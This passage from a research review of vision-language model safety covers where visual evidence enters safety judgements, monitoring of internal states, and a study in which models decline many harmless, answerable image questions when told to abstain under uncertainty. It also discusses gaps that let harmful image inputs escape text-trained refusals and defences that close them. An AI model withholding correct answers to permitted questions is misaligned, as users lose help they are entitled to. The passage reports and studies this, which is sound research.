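Copying the states of the changed image region had a large effect in the earlier layers. In later layers that effect disappeared, and copying the state at the last position of the prompt had an effect instead. For the image pairs, the average effect at the last position first exceeded one half in layer 44 of 64 in Qwen, 18 of 28 in InternVL and 26 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero. Visual evidence can therefore influence a safety judgement. But the researchers could trace this only in pairs the model judged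 correctly, and in 46 of the 60 image pairs the pictures also differed slightly outside the intended region.

The models often gave wrong answers about the images. Qwen and Gemma got both versions right in 25 of the 60 image pairs, and InternVL in 15, which is no better than guessing. A simple readout of the last position's state at these layers predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, but it predicted the correct label much less well. Monitoring that state would tell an operator what the model is about to answer, but it wouldn't provide an independent check on whether the answer is right. The study didn't swap encoders, so it can't show how many of the errors came from the encoder.

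### When caution hides what the model can see

Safety behaviour can also prevent correct answers to harmless questions. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three chat models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. Qwen3-VL-8B declined no questions without the instruction, but with it declined 32% on VQA-v2, a general test, and 56% on POPE, which asks whether an object is present.

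The researchers argue that the models still detect the answer in the picture. Corrupting the picture changed the score of the first word of the response, even when the model declined to answer. But in those cases the first word is part of the refusal, so the test shows only that the picture influences the refusal.

A better test is to suppress the refusal and check the answers. Gupta and Chakraborty subtracted the average difference between the model's internal states on questions it abstained from and on questions it answered. The table gives percentages before and after this subtraction.

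| Model and test | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

On VQA-v2, most of the answers Qwen3-VL had withheld were correct. On POPE, its wrong answers rose by 30 points and its correct ones by 27. Guessing would have done about as well on POPE's yes-or-no questions, so abstaining was probably reasonable. Phi-3-Vision, however, seems to have withheld many correct answers on POPE.

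The instruction in this study concerns uncertainty, not harmful content, so the result may not carry over to refusals learned in safety training. But the study does show that strengthening refusals could make a model answer fewer harmless questions correctly. Pushing Qwen3-VL's states in the opposite direction raised abstentions on VQA-v2 from 32% to 45% and lowered correct answers from 63% to 51%. Defences like VLM-Guard's, which also push a model towards refusing, need to be tested for this effect on harmless questions.

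### Is image safety data simply missing?

A simpler explanation for the missing refusals may be that nobody trained the model to refuse dangerous pictures. Xu and colleagues note that LLaVA-type training includes few harmful pictures and no safety training on images. Yang and colleagues describe training on image safety data as effective but expensive.

Missing data and the internal gap may both contribute to the problem. The gap may stop text refusals from carrying over to pictures, and training on harmful pictures may teach the model to refuse them anyway. Neither explanation is complete on its own, because VLM-Guard, TGA and ReGap all reduced harmful answers without teaching the model to refuse harmful pictures, and ReGap left most of the problem in place.

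None of these experiments compares the two explanations directly. Xu and colleagues left out methods trained on harmful pictures because they considered the comparison unfair. A useful experiment would train three copies of one chat model, the first with a gap penalty, the second on refusals of harmful pictures, and the third on the same number of text refusals. Researchers would then measure harmful answers, refusals of harmless questions and the internal gap in each copy. If the second copy learned to refuse harmful pictures while its gap stayed the same, closing the gap couldn't be necessary for safe behaviour.
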